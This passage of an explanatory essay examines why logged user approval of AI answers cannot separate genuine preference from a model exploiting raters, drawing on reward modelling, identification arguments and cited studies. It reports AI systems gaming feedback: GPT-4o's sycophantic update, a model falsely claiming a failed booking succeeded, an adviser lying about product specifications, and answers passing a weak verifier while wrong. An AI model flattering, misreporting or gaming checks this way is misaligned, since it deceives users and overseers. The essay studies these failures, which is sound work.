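# Why observational feedback data rarely separates model exploitation from genuine user preference

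## What does a rise in user approval show, and what are its two explanations?

User approval is any favourable signal that a person gives about an answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI. Developers count these signals to judge whether a new version improves on the old one, and some train the next version to earn more of them. Approval sometimes rises when answers become more flattering, confident or agreeable. Users may have wanted such answers, or the answers may exploit weaknesses in their judgement, leading them to approve of things they would reject if they knew more. A developer should keep the change if users got what they wanted and undo it if the answers misled them, but ratings collected during ordinary use usually fit both explanations.

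### How companies collect approval and train on it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals the company checks when it tries a new ChatGPT model on a small number of users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. A thumb is a verdict on one answer with nothing to compare it to. A side-by-side vote gives only an order. Usage contains no verdict at all, so somebody has to decide what it means. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), for instance, researchers labelled a chatbot's message 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the user left, reasoning that people tend to quit after a poor message. (People also quit once they have what they came for.)

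Most answers get no rating. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of BlenderBot 3, Meta's public research chatbot, liked between 3.4% and 4% of its messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 0.1% of messages on the Meta AI assistant received a heart, or "Love Reaction". When crowdworkers judged BlenderBot 3 messages that users had rated, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. Users may have been wrong about the other 30% of likes, or they may have had reasons that a stranger reading the conversation could not see.

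To train on approval, a developer needs scores for answers that nobody has rated. A reward model, which is a second model that learns to predict people's verdicts, supplies them. For side-by-side votes the usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain from a statistician's side. Each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

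$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance. The developer fits the scores that make the actual votes most probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. The formula that links scores to votes has no term for why people voted, so any quality that wins votes raises the score, whether it is correctness or compliments to the voter.

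Users give thumbs and hearts to a single response without comparing it with another, so developers handle this feedback a little differently. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on a million examples from Meta AI to estimate the chance that a message would receive a heart. In training, they gave that estimate a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside scores for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, which is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the situation do not warrant.

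### What a log records and what an experiment adds

Observational feedback data are records of user approval from ordinary use, where nobody controlled who saw which answer or who chose to rate it. In an experiment, the experimenter controls at least part of this, usually by randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant. The Meta study contains both kinds of data, which makes the difference easy to see.

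In the observational part of their study, Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in days 8 to 14. Giving hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjustment for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. But users chose when to give hearts, so the link could reflect confounding, in which a third factor is correlated with the one under study and distorts its apparent effect. For example, someone who enjoys chatting with machines may give hearts freely and also come back the next week, which would produce the same link even if the hearts carried no information about the answers.

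The researchers randomly assigned users to an assistant with no training on hearts, a moderate amount or an aggressive amount, with at least a million prompts in each group. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with moderate training and by 28% with aggressive training, from a base of 0.1% of messages to about 0.110% and 0.128%. The moderate gain is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), and the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The aggressive gain looks solid. Random assignment spread cheerful and grumpy users evenly across the groups, so the training must have produced the extra hearts.

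A clean experiment on approval can identify what caused the rise, but not why users gave the hearts, and each user still decided whether to react at all. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people got more of what they wanted.

### Six more points, two explanations

Suppose an assistant's thumbs-up rate rises from 70% to 76% after an update makes it more agreeable. The same 100 people rate answers to the same 100 requests before and after the update. Suppose also that all 70 users who approved before the update would have stood by their thumbs-up after learning the relevant facts and taking time to reflect. What a user would approve of under those conditions is the user's *considered preference*.

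The preference explanation is that the update gave people more of what they want when they think it over. If so, they would stand by all 76 approvals even if they knew of any faults in the answers. The exploitation explanation is that the update gained approval through features that win ratings without giving people more of what they want on reflection. If so, 12 of the 76 approvals come from people who would withdraw them if they knew what was wrong with the answer, which leaves 64.

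| | Thumbs-up in the log | Would survive facts and reflection | Change from before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70 | 70 | |
| After, preference explanation | 76 | 76 | +6 |
| After, exploitation explanation | 76 | 64 | −6 |
| After, one possible mixed case | 76 | 73 | +3 |

Logged approval is 76 in all three "after" rows. Under exploitation, approval that would last falls from 70 to 64, so at least six people who used to get an answer they would have stood by no longer get one. The harm therefore goes beyond the six extra thumbs-up. An agreeable answer can displace a sound one that the same user would also have liked.

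In the mixed row, three people would withdraw their approval, so users gain from the update, but only half as much as the log suggests. If six people withdrew it, there would be no lasting gain, and if more than six did, the update would have made things worse. So the useful question for a developer is how many people would withdraw their approval, and "preference or exploitation?" is shorthand for that question.

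Real cases do look mixed. After training on hearts, Meta's assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Warmth is plausibly a good part of what people want from those conversations, which favours the preference explanation. Yet the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the helpfulness score fell by 4% with moderate training and 16% with aggressive training. (That score is itself the output of a model trained on annotators' votes, so it is no final authority either.)

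"More agreeable" also covers several traits that people judge differently. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people across three samples read conversations with a chatbot and rate its behaviour. Of the three components of sycophancy they found, excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot, and obsequiousness, meaning excessive flattery and eagerness to please, with unfavourable ones. Uncritical agreement had no clear association in either direction. An update that increases all three could please users with its enthusiasm while misleading them with its agreement. However, these participants were reading replies to somebody else, and flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at another person.

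### Exploitation without intent

"Exploitation" here describes how approval came about, and does not require the model to have any aim of its own or a plan to deceive. The clearest example in the Meta study is the word "bye". Users often leave a heart as they sign off, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training raised the share of answers with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. An algorithm that strengthens whatever has gone with hearts before is enough to produce this behavior.

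Much worse behaviour can arise in the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because this earned better feedback than admitting the error. The researchers attribute such results to imperfect feedback, since people like validation, rate before the consequences arrive, and don't see everything the assistant does. They built these weaknesses into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit such weaknesses, but not how often real users have them.

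### Four things "genuine preference" can mean

The verdict so far has rested on considered preference, which is only one of the possible standards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that an AI system that follows people's revealed preferences, those shown by their behaviour, has a different goal from one that follows their ideal preferences, their interests or their values. At least four meanings of "genuine preference" matter for a single rating.

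*Momentary liking* is what the user approves of on the spot, and it is the nearest thing to what a thumb records.

*Informed preference* is what the user would prefer if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medication B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, the drug that works.

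*Preference on reflection* is what the user would settle on after careful thought. Even a well-informed user can act against it. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who knows what the drug does and decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without it, but still gives in to the urge. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), people rarely have fully formed preferences and often form them while reflecting, so the way somebody prompts the reflection may shape the result. People also can't reliably identify their own motives. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as their main reason for wanting AI help, but their actual choices had almost no relation to urgency and a fairly strong one (a correlation of about 0.6) to the effort involved.

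*Preference endorsed later* is what the user approves of after seeing the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with momentary liking in a simulated shop, where one language model advised and another played the customer. A purchase that missed the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on price. When the adviser was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell below zero. One adviser falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two products had it. When the customer saw a simulated outcome before rating, training improved both satisfaction and purchase value.

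Approval of a flattering answer can reflect a genuine preference in some of these senses but not others. Suppose a man has finished his first novel and asks an assistant whether it is ready for literary agents. The assistant calls it gripping and tells him to send it out, but the middle third drags so badly that most agents would stop reading there. He gives the answer a thumbs-up, so by momentary liking the preference is genuine. By informed preference it isn't, because he would have wanted to hear about the middle third had he known of the problem. Suppose he then reflects on the answer, still unaware of the problem. He has been rewriting for six years and has shown the book to nobody, and he concludes that he needed a push more than another round of criticism, so he still approves. Whether he endorses the answer later depends on how agents respond. He resents it after thirty rejections,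 but is grateful for the same answer if one agent loves the book.

His considered preference is what he would prefer if he knew the missing fact and had time to think. He would most likely withdraw the thumbs-up, because the assistant could have encouraged him and still mentioned the middle third. But he might keep it if he wanted the courage to send the thing at all, so flattery doesn't automatically fail this standard.

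Considered preference is the best of the available standards for separating the two explanations. If momentary liking were enough, exploitation would be impossible by definition, because every sincere thumbs-up would count as genuine preference. Later endorsement depends on luck as well as the quality of the answer, and the user's tastes may change in the meantime, perhaps under the assistant's influence. Using an expert's view of what is good for the user would replace the user's judgement with the expert's. Considered preference corrects for the user's mistakes and haste but still judges by the user's own values, which is also Harsanyi's reason for favouring informed preferences.

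*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Giving users facts and time to think should help with missing information and vague wishes. It may do little for adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their hopes to avoid disappointment. These people may keep approving of a poor answer however long they think about it.

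Nobody can observe a considered preference directly. Harsanyi makes the same point about informed preferences, which he calls theoretical constructs. The company in the example can count 76 thumbs-up, but to learn how many reflect considered preferences, it has to find out or infer what those users would say in a situation that most of them never reach.

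## Could more approval data ever decide between the explanations?

Collecting more ratings reduces sampling error. With 100 ratings, an approval rate of 76% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a six-point rise might be luck. With a million ratings, the standard error falls to about 0.04 points, and chance can't plausibly explain the rise. But the extra ratings don't show why users approved, because both explanations predict a rate of 76%.

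This is a failure of identification, not a problem of sample size. A kind of data identifies an explanation if an unlimited amount of it would fit that explanation and none of its rivals. One line of algebra shows why approval ratings don't meet this condition.

### Ratings fix only a sum

Let *A* be the share of users who approve of an answer, and *C* the share who would approve of it on considered preference. The two differ because users make mistakes in both directions. A share *F* approve although they would reject the answer on reflection, and a share *M* reject it although they would approve on reflection. To get from *C* to *A*, take away the approvals that users failed to give and add the ones they gave by mistake:

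$$A = C - M + F = C + E, \qquad E = F - M$$

*E* is the net rater error. The log records only *A*, which stays the same if *C* rises and *E* falls by the same amount. The only limit is that every share must lie between 0% and 100%. An approval rate of 76% is therefore consistent with any *C* from 0%, where every approval is a mistake, to 100%, where every rejection is a mistake.

The same holds for changes. Under the preference explanation, the six-point rise in the running example means that *C* rose by six and *E* did not change. Under the exploitation explanation, *C* fell by six and *E* rose by twelve.

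Under both explanations, the same people ask the same questions, get the same answers and give the same ratings. The explanations differ only in whether users would still give 12 of the 76 approvals after reflection. Nobody tests that, so the logs are identical, and they would still be identical with a million users in the same proportions. Because every possible log is equally probable under both explanations, a developer who starts out 60% confident in the preference explanation should remain 60% confident after seeing the data.

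A more detailed log does not solve this problem. The developer can calculate *A* separately for medical questions and for poems, or for flattering and blunt answers, but each rate is still the sum of a *C* and an *E*. The text may clearly show that the popular answers are flattering, but it doesn't show whether users would, on reflection, want flattery, which is the question in dispute. Randomly assigning users to versions doesn't reveal the split between *C* and *E* either.

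Side-by-side votes have the same problem in a different form. Suppose each score in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model is made up of the answer's considered value *u* and a pull *b* on the voter that has nothing to do with that value. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((u_A - u_B) + (b_A - b_B)\big)$$

A flattering answer that wins 73% of votes against a candid one leads by about one point on a log-odds scale. It may be one point better, or it may be one point worse and gain two points from flattery.

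### Complete knowledge of behaviour is not enough either

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observing everything a person does, not just their ratings, would not be enough to determine what that person wants. They describe a person by two hidden parts. The *reward* assigns a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The *planner* turns that reward into behaviour, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation could add nothing.

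Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy. The short proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. They then construct three pairs of reward and planner that fit whatever the person does. Here are the pairs for the novelist from the previous section, who gave a thumbs-up to unearned praise for his book.

| Pair | Reward | Planner | What the thumbs-up then means |
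|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | He approved because he wanted to |
| Anti-rational | The same numbers with the sign reversed | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | He detests the answer, and reliably approves of what he detests |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces his behaviour whatever the reward | He wants nothing, and the click is a reflex |

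Nobody would seriously believe the last two, but his behaviour can't rule them out, because all three pairs predict it perfectly. When several theories fit the data, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which means favouring the simplest. The paper's main result is that this fails here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only a few more lines, which run the planner on the reward, to produce the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table is the policy plus a few lines, such as "return zero" or "pick the largest", so all three are at or near the minimum complexity. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds almost no length. An account in which the novelist wants honest criticism but often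 fails to act on that wish is therefore about as simple as one in which he hates honest criticism and all his successes and failures are swapped.

A believable account is probably longer than these because it has to specify where he errs and by how much. The paper's example is anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details, which the indifferent planner leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they argue for this step but don't prove it. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since anybody could invent one in which the true account is the shortest program. They find that some obvious repairs fail. Counting the program's running time doesn't help. Penalising the complexity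 of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the rational pair has a very simple planner.

Common sense rules out the account of a man who approves of what he detests, but flattery is a harder case because both of its rival explanations are plausible. An appendix to the paper discusses manipulative advertising, where a person buys a product after seeing an advertisement but behaves differently without it. In one account that fits this behavior, the buyer is rational and really does want the product once the advertisement has run. In another, the buyer's wants never changed, and the advertisement led them to act against those wants. If a flattering answer replaces the advertisement and a thumbs-up replaces the purchase, these become the preference and exploitation explanations.

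A poker example from another appendix shows that opposite motives can lead to the same action when paired with different beliefs. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he does have them.

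Economists have the same problem with data on people's choices. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) observes that choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly handle this by assuming what people expect. He recommends asking people for probabilities instead. Suppose someone asks the novelist how likely it is that an agent will take his book. If he answers 60%, he seems to have taken the praise as information, and he was misinformed. If he answers 5% and still likes the reply, he probably wanted encouragement. He gives the same thumbs-up in both cases, and an ordinary feedback log doesn't record his estimate.

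### A training record with no trace of its errors

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a similar result about language model training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. For programming tasks, the verifier may run the model's code against a set of tests. Code that passes those tests but fails on cases they leave out is an *accepted error*. Moya and colleagues ask what can be learned about such errors from a complete training record, which includes every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's internal parameters and the gradients used to adjust them.

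Their Proposition 4.1 compares a clean world, in which every accepted answer is correct, with a faulty world, in which some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier, the starting model, the training method and the random draws are the same in both. The argument then goes one training step at a time:

1. At the start, the two records are identical.
2. If they are identical up to some step, the same prompt comes next and the same model writes the same answer to it.
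3. The verifier returns the same verdict, because the verdict depends on the answer and not on the hidden truth about it.
4. Training therefore makes the same adjustment, and the records are still identical after the step.

Model exploitation and genuine user preference produce the same approval data, however long training runs. An alarm that uses only this data will go off in both cases or in neither. Averaged over the random draws, its chance of catching real errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

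Proposition 4.2 also rules out a guarantee of finding the errors when the developer already knows they exist. For any world with both correct and incorrect accepted answers, there is a second world in which every accepted answer has the opposite label. Both worlds contain errors and produce the same record. Any guess about whether a particular accepted answer is correct will be right in one world and wrong in the other, so the chance of a mistake is 50% or more in at least one of them.

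By Proposition 4.3, a developer who doesn't know which answers are wrong also can't be sure that training will make errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. The errors in one world are the correct answers in its mirror image, so an adjustment that succeeds in the first makes correct answers rarer in the second. The developer can't tell from the record which world they are in. The usual penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version doesn't help, since it limits how much the model changes but can't guarantee that it changes for the better.

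A model's answers can be accepted far more often than they are correct. In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. They deliberately put a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending in each prompt. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experimenters knew how many were correct because they had a full answer key, which a company with only the verifier's verdicts would lack.

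These propositions rule out any guarantee that an alarm will be right in every world that fits the record. An alarm may still be right in a particular world, by luck or because its designer knew something about the task. The same paper shows that checking whether some answers are actually correct can supply the missing information.

### From automatic checkers to people

The steps of the proof also apply to users if we replace the verdict with the thumb rating and correctness with considered approval. Users click the same buttons in both worlds, so anything a developer computes from the clicks is also the same. The analogy is imperfect in a few respects, though.

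Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but users do reject answers that they would approve of on reflection. This makes the developer's problem harder. Moya and colleagues note that dropping the assumption adds compatible worlds and removes none, so the indistinguishable pairs remain. In the running example, suppose that 12 of the 76 people who approved would not have done so on reflection, and that 12 of the 24 who gave a thumbs-down would have approved had they known more. Considered approval is then 64 + 12 = 76, the same as the logged rate, even though 24 of the 100 people misjudged their answer.

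Unlike a checker's verdict, a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down comes from the same mind as their considered preference, so the two are probably related. A world in which every approval is a mistake is hardly credible, and it is reasonable to drop such extreme worlds from the comparison. But the two worlds of the running example disagree about 12 people in 100, and nothing about human nature in general makes either one absurd.

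Finally, Moya and colleagues assume that their record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts, but real conversations sometimes contain more. The novelist may write back in March to say that thirty agents have turned him down, which is evidence about the earlier answer. This is consistent with the propositions, which concern only what can be learned from the approvals.

### Longer sessions and happier users

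Some companies treat continued use as approval, and here too a rise fits opposite accounts of what happened to users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model an online platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy but sees only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user actually wants. After each item, such as a post or a video, the reflective side still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side may carry the user on to another item anyway, with probability *p* each time. While interest lasts, an average item is worth $\bar v$ to the user. Every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. For a user who visits at all, the average session length *T* and the average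 net benefit *S* are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The impulsive side's term lengthens the session in one formula and reduces the benefit in the other. To see what this does, set $\bar v$ = 4 and *W* = 1, and let the platform change its content in one of two ways:

| | *q* | *p* | Average session (items) | Benefit to the user |
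|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Content that holds interest for longer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 14 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 2 |

Both changes double the average session length, but the benefit nearly triples under one and falls by more than half under the other. Exchanging *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, not just the average, so a billion logged sessions would look the same under both changes.

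In the model, a warning sign appears only late. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, sessions grow to an average of eight items, at which point the user's benefit has fallen to zero. Beyond that, the user stops visiting, and engagement drops from its peak to zero. This drop depends on users being able to predict how a visit will go. Someone who keeps returning to a flattering assistant because they believe its misleading answers may not realize anything is wrong, so engagement may never drop.

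### Which assumptions about raters would be enough?

A sceptic may reply that this argument would also imply that people can't work out what others want from behaviour alone, yet they do so every day and often agree with one another. The sceptic would therefore expect a few modest assumptions about raters to decide between the explanations.

The sceptic is right in principle, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They argue that people can infer one another's preferences from behaviour because they share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Nobody could have derived these beliefs from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example. If a man is red in the face and shouting insults at you, he is probably angry, and that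 is probably not a good thing. The disagreement is therefore about which assumption to make, and whether anyone should believe it when the answers are flattering.

Developers who train on votes and read the scores of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model as people's real preferences already make a very strong assumption. They assume that each voter is *noisily rational*, meaning that the voter usually picks the better answer and errs only at random, mostly when the two are close. In the notation above, this means the pull *b* is the same for every answer. Votes then identify differences in considered value, but only because the assumption rules out exploitation in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that human errors are systematic, and that inference based on noisy rationality can go wrong when people repeat the same mistake.

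A weaker assumption allows systematic errors and says only that the update left them alone. Let *f* be the chance that a user approves of an answer they would reject on reflection, and *m* the chance that a user rejects an answer they would approve of on reflection. Then

$$A = (1-m)\,C + f\,(1-C), \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = \frac{A-f}{1-f-m}$$

If *f* and *m* are the same before and after the update, and add up to less than 1, then *C* rises whenever *A* rises. The developer doesn't need to know the exact rates to conclude this. But the exploitation explanation is that flattering answers raise *f*, so a developer who assumes *f* is constant has already assumed that the explanation is false.

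It is more promising to accept that *f* may have gone up and ask by how much. Take the running example, with no errors before the update and no wrongly rejected answers after it:

| Chance that users approve of an answer they would reject on reflection (*f*) | Considered approval after the update | Change from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | +6 points |
| 10% | about 73% | about +3 points |
| 20% | 70% | none |
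| 33% | 64% | −6 points |

A developer who could be sure that *f* was below 20% could conclude from the ratings that users had gained. That limit might be easy to defend for recipes that people cook before rating, but nobody knows whether it holds for praise of someone's own novel. Evidence for the limit has to come from outside the ratings, because every row of the table produces the same 76%.

Another way out is to know beforehand which features of an answer people value. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features related to preference, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on viewers' weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a user watches to the end is

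$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's tastes and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from the user's weaknesses. Once again the behaviour depends only on a sum. A system that starts out knowing only the user's tastes gets as many videos watched as one that knows only the weaknesses. With full knowledge of both, the system gets about 77% of its videos watched, and the user would have been better off doing something else. Always recommending the video that the user would like best leaves the user better off but lowers the figure to about 46%.

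The simulated systems can still learn a user's tastes from viewing records, because the designers labelled the features in advance. Without those labels, the same records would show which ten features draw the user in, but not which of them the user values. Some features of real answers are easy to label, such as the repeated "bye" that Meta's training on hearts produced, which is exploitation because nobody values it. Flattery, confidence and agreement are much harder to label, because encouragement is part of what many people want, confidence is useful when the assistant is right, and agreement is correct whenever the user is.

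A developer can also trust some choices more than others. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a way to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. Option *x* ranks above option *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose that users pick the flattering review in a quick vote and the candid one after a night's sleep. Then neither review ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel allow "principled refinements", and an obvious one is to set aside suspect choices. Here those would presumably be the quick votes, and without them the candid review would rank higher. But to justify setting them aside, the developer needs information that the votes don't contain about how people made them, for instance that the voters had misread the review or had no time to check it.

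Kleinberg and colleagues derive similar conditions for time spent on a platform. Maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can't confirm either condition from session lengths. It could learn more from a short survey after each session, if people report their satisfaction reasonably accurately. In the numerical example, two platforms with identical logs would get different survey answers. Average satisfaction rises with session length where the content holds interest for longer, but eventually falls where the content is harder to put down.

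Approval data can therefore decide between the explanations when we have good independent reason to believe one of these assumptions. We have such a reason for "bye", and we may have one for recipes. We rarely have one for flattering, confident or agreeable answers, because it is unclear whether such answers change the mistakes people make, and we would need some evidence about that to justify any of the assumptions.

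## What would users have said about another answer, or about the same answer if better informed?

A thumbs-up records what one user thought of one answer, given what that user knew at the time. To judge whether a more flattering answer served the user better, a developer would need to know what the same user would have said about a different answer, or about the same answer if they had known more. Statisticians call these unobserved outcomes *counterfactuals*.

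Write $A(y, s)$ for a user's approval of answer *y* given information *s*, with 1 for approval and 0 for anything else. Let $s_0$ be what the user knows when rating, and let $s^*$ be the conditions for a considered preference, namely the relevant facts and time to reflect. The log records $A(y, s_0)$ for the answer that the user saw. It lacks two things:

- The **other-answer counterfactual**, $A(y', s_0)$, is what the same user, knowing no more than before, would have said about a different answer *y′*.
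- The **informed counterfactual**, $A(y, s^*)$, is what the same user, given $s^*$, would have said about the same answer.

The novelist who gave a thumbs-up to unearned praise could instead have received a reply, *y′*, that encouraged him but mentioned the dragging middle third. The log doesn't show whether he would have liked that reply too, or whether he would keep his thumbs-up for the praise after learning about the middle third. Knowing one wouldn't settle the other, because he might have disliked the candid reply on the spot but still wished, once he knew about the problem, that he had received it.

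### Recovering a verdict on another answer

Engineers call ratings of this kind *bandit feedback*, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout from the machine he played. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) explains that the log holds a reward only for the option the system chose. So a 90% approval rate for flattering answers doesn't show that flattery caused the approval. The users who got those answers may have asked easier questions, or they may have been just as happy with a plain reply.

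A developer can run last month's prompts through a new model overnight, but last month's users are not there to rate the results. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, point out that generating text is cheap, while having experts grade it or waiting for real outcomes is expensive. A second model can predict what those users would have said, but it has learned from ratings of the old answers. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a predictor on one model's answers and applied it to four other models. It worked for three and overrated the fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful.

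A side-by-side vote comes closer, because the same user judges two answers to the same request, so neither answer benefits from having gone to a more cheerful person. But the vote covers only those two answers, and both may have the same fault. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of comparisons between slightly different answers. If both replies call the novel gripping and one is a little warmer, the novelist's vote doesn't show how he would have taken the candid reply.

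When the answers do differ in substance, comparing them can change what the user knows. If one reply mentions the problem in the middle third, the novelist reads about it before he votes, so his information has moved from $s_0$ slightly towards $s^*$. But the replies disagree about whether the book is ready, and he has no independent way to check which is right, so he may believe the one he prefers.

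Developers can also try to get the other-answer counterfactual out of old logs by reweighting them, a method called off-policy evaluation. Suppose that, for one kind of request, the old version flatters in 20% of its answers and is candid in the other 80%. Users approve of 90% of the flattering answers and 60% of the candid ones, so overall approval is 66%. The new version will flatter half the time. To predict its approval rate, the developer counts each old flattering answer 2.5 times (50/20) and each candid one 0.625 times (50/80):

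$$0.2 \times 2.5 \times 90\% \;+\; 0.8 \times 0.625 \times 60\% \;=\; 75\%$$

In general, an answer *y* to prompt *x* gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that a version gives that answer. If the old version never flattered, the denominator for flattering answers is zero and the log contains no such answers to count. Reweighting therefore works only where the old version sometimes gave the answers that the new one favours.

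This condition is very hard to meet with free text, because the option is the whole answer. Suppose the new version writes an answer, and the old version is just 1% less likely to choose each word of it. Over 500 words, the old version is about 150 times less likely to write the full answer, so if that answer does appear in the log, it has to be counted about 150 times.

Landesberg and Narayan tried reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. For new models that differed meaningfully from the one that produced the log, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell inside the region that contains 90% of the new model's answers. The probabilities were also unreliable. A clone of the logging model should get a weight of 1 for every answer, but the computed weights varied so much that the sample was only as informative as one 26% of its size. When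 the researchers used the reweighted logs to judge which of two models was better, they were right 38% of the time with a standard method and 47% after stabilising the weights, both slightly or well below the 50% expected from guessing. Generating fresh answers and scoring them with a calibrated judge was right 94% of the time. GPT-5 supplied the "correct" scores, so these success rates may not carry over to real users' verdicts, but the lack of overlap between old and new answers does not depend on who judges them.

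Reweighting is more promising when the options are few. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied it to the tool and style that an automated health coach chose, and ignored the coach's exact words. The paper capped the weights at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached the cap. It also corrected for the estimated chance that a user would leave a rating. A developer could treat "flattering" and "candid" as two styles in the same way and estimate how much approval flattery gets.

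Other methods, such as the one in *OTROPE* (2026), aim to correct for the difference between old logs and newer models without computing these probabilities. But even a flawless method would recover only the average of $A(y', s_0)$, because all the ratings come from people who knew $s_0$, and weighting them differently can't reveal how people who knew more would have rated the answers.

### What a perfect A/B test settles

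An A/B test compares approval between users whom the developer has assigned at random to the old version or the new one, as in Meta's experiment with hearts. Each group's average shows how the other group would have responded to the same version, so on average random assignment supplies the other-answer counterfactual. With a bar for the average over users, the test estimates

$$\bar A(y_{\text{new}}, s_0) - \bar A(y_{\text{old}}, s_0)$$

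whereas the developer wants to know

$$\bar A(y_{\text{new}}, s^*) - \bar A(y_{\text{old}}, s^*)$$

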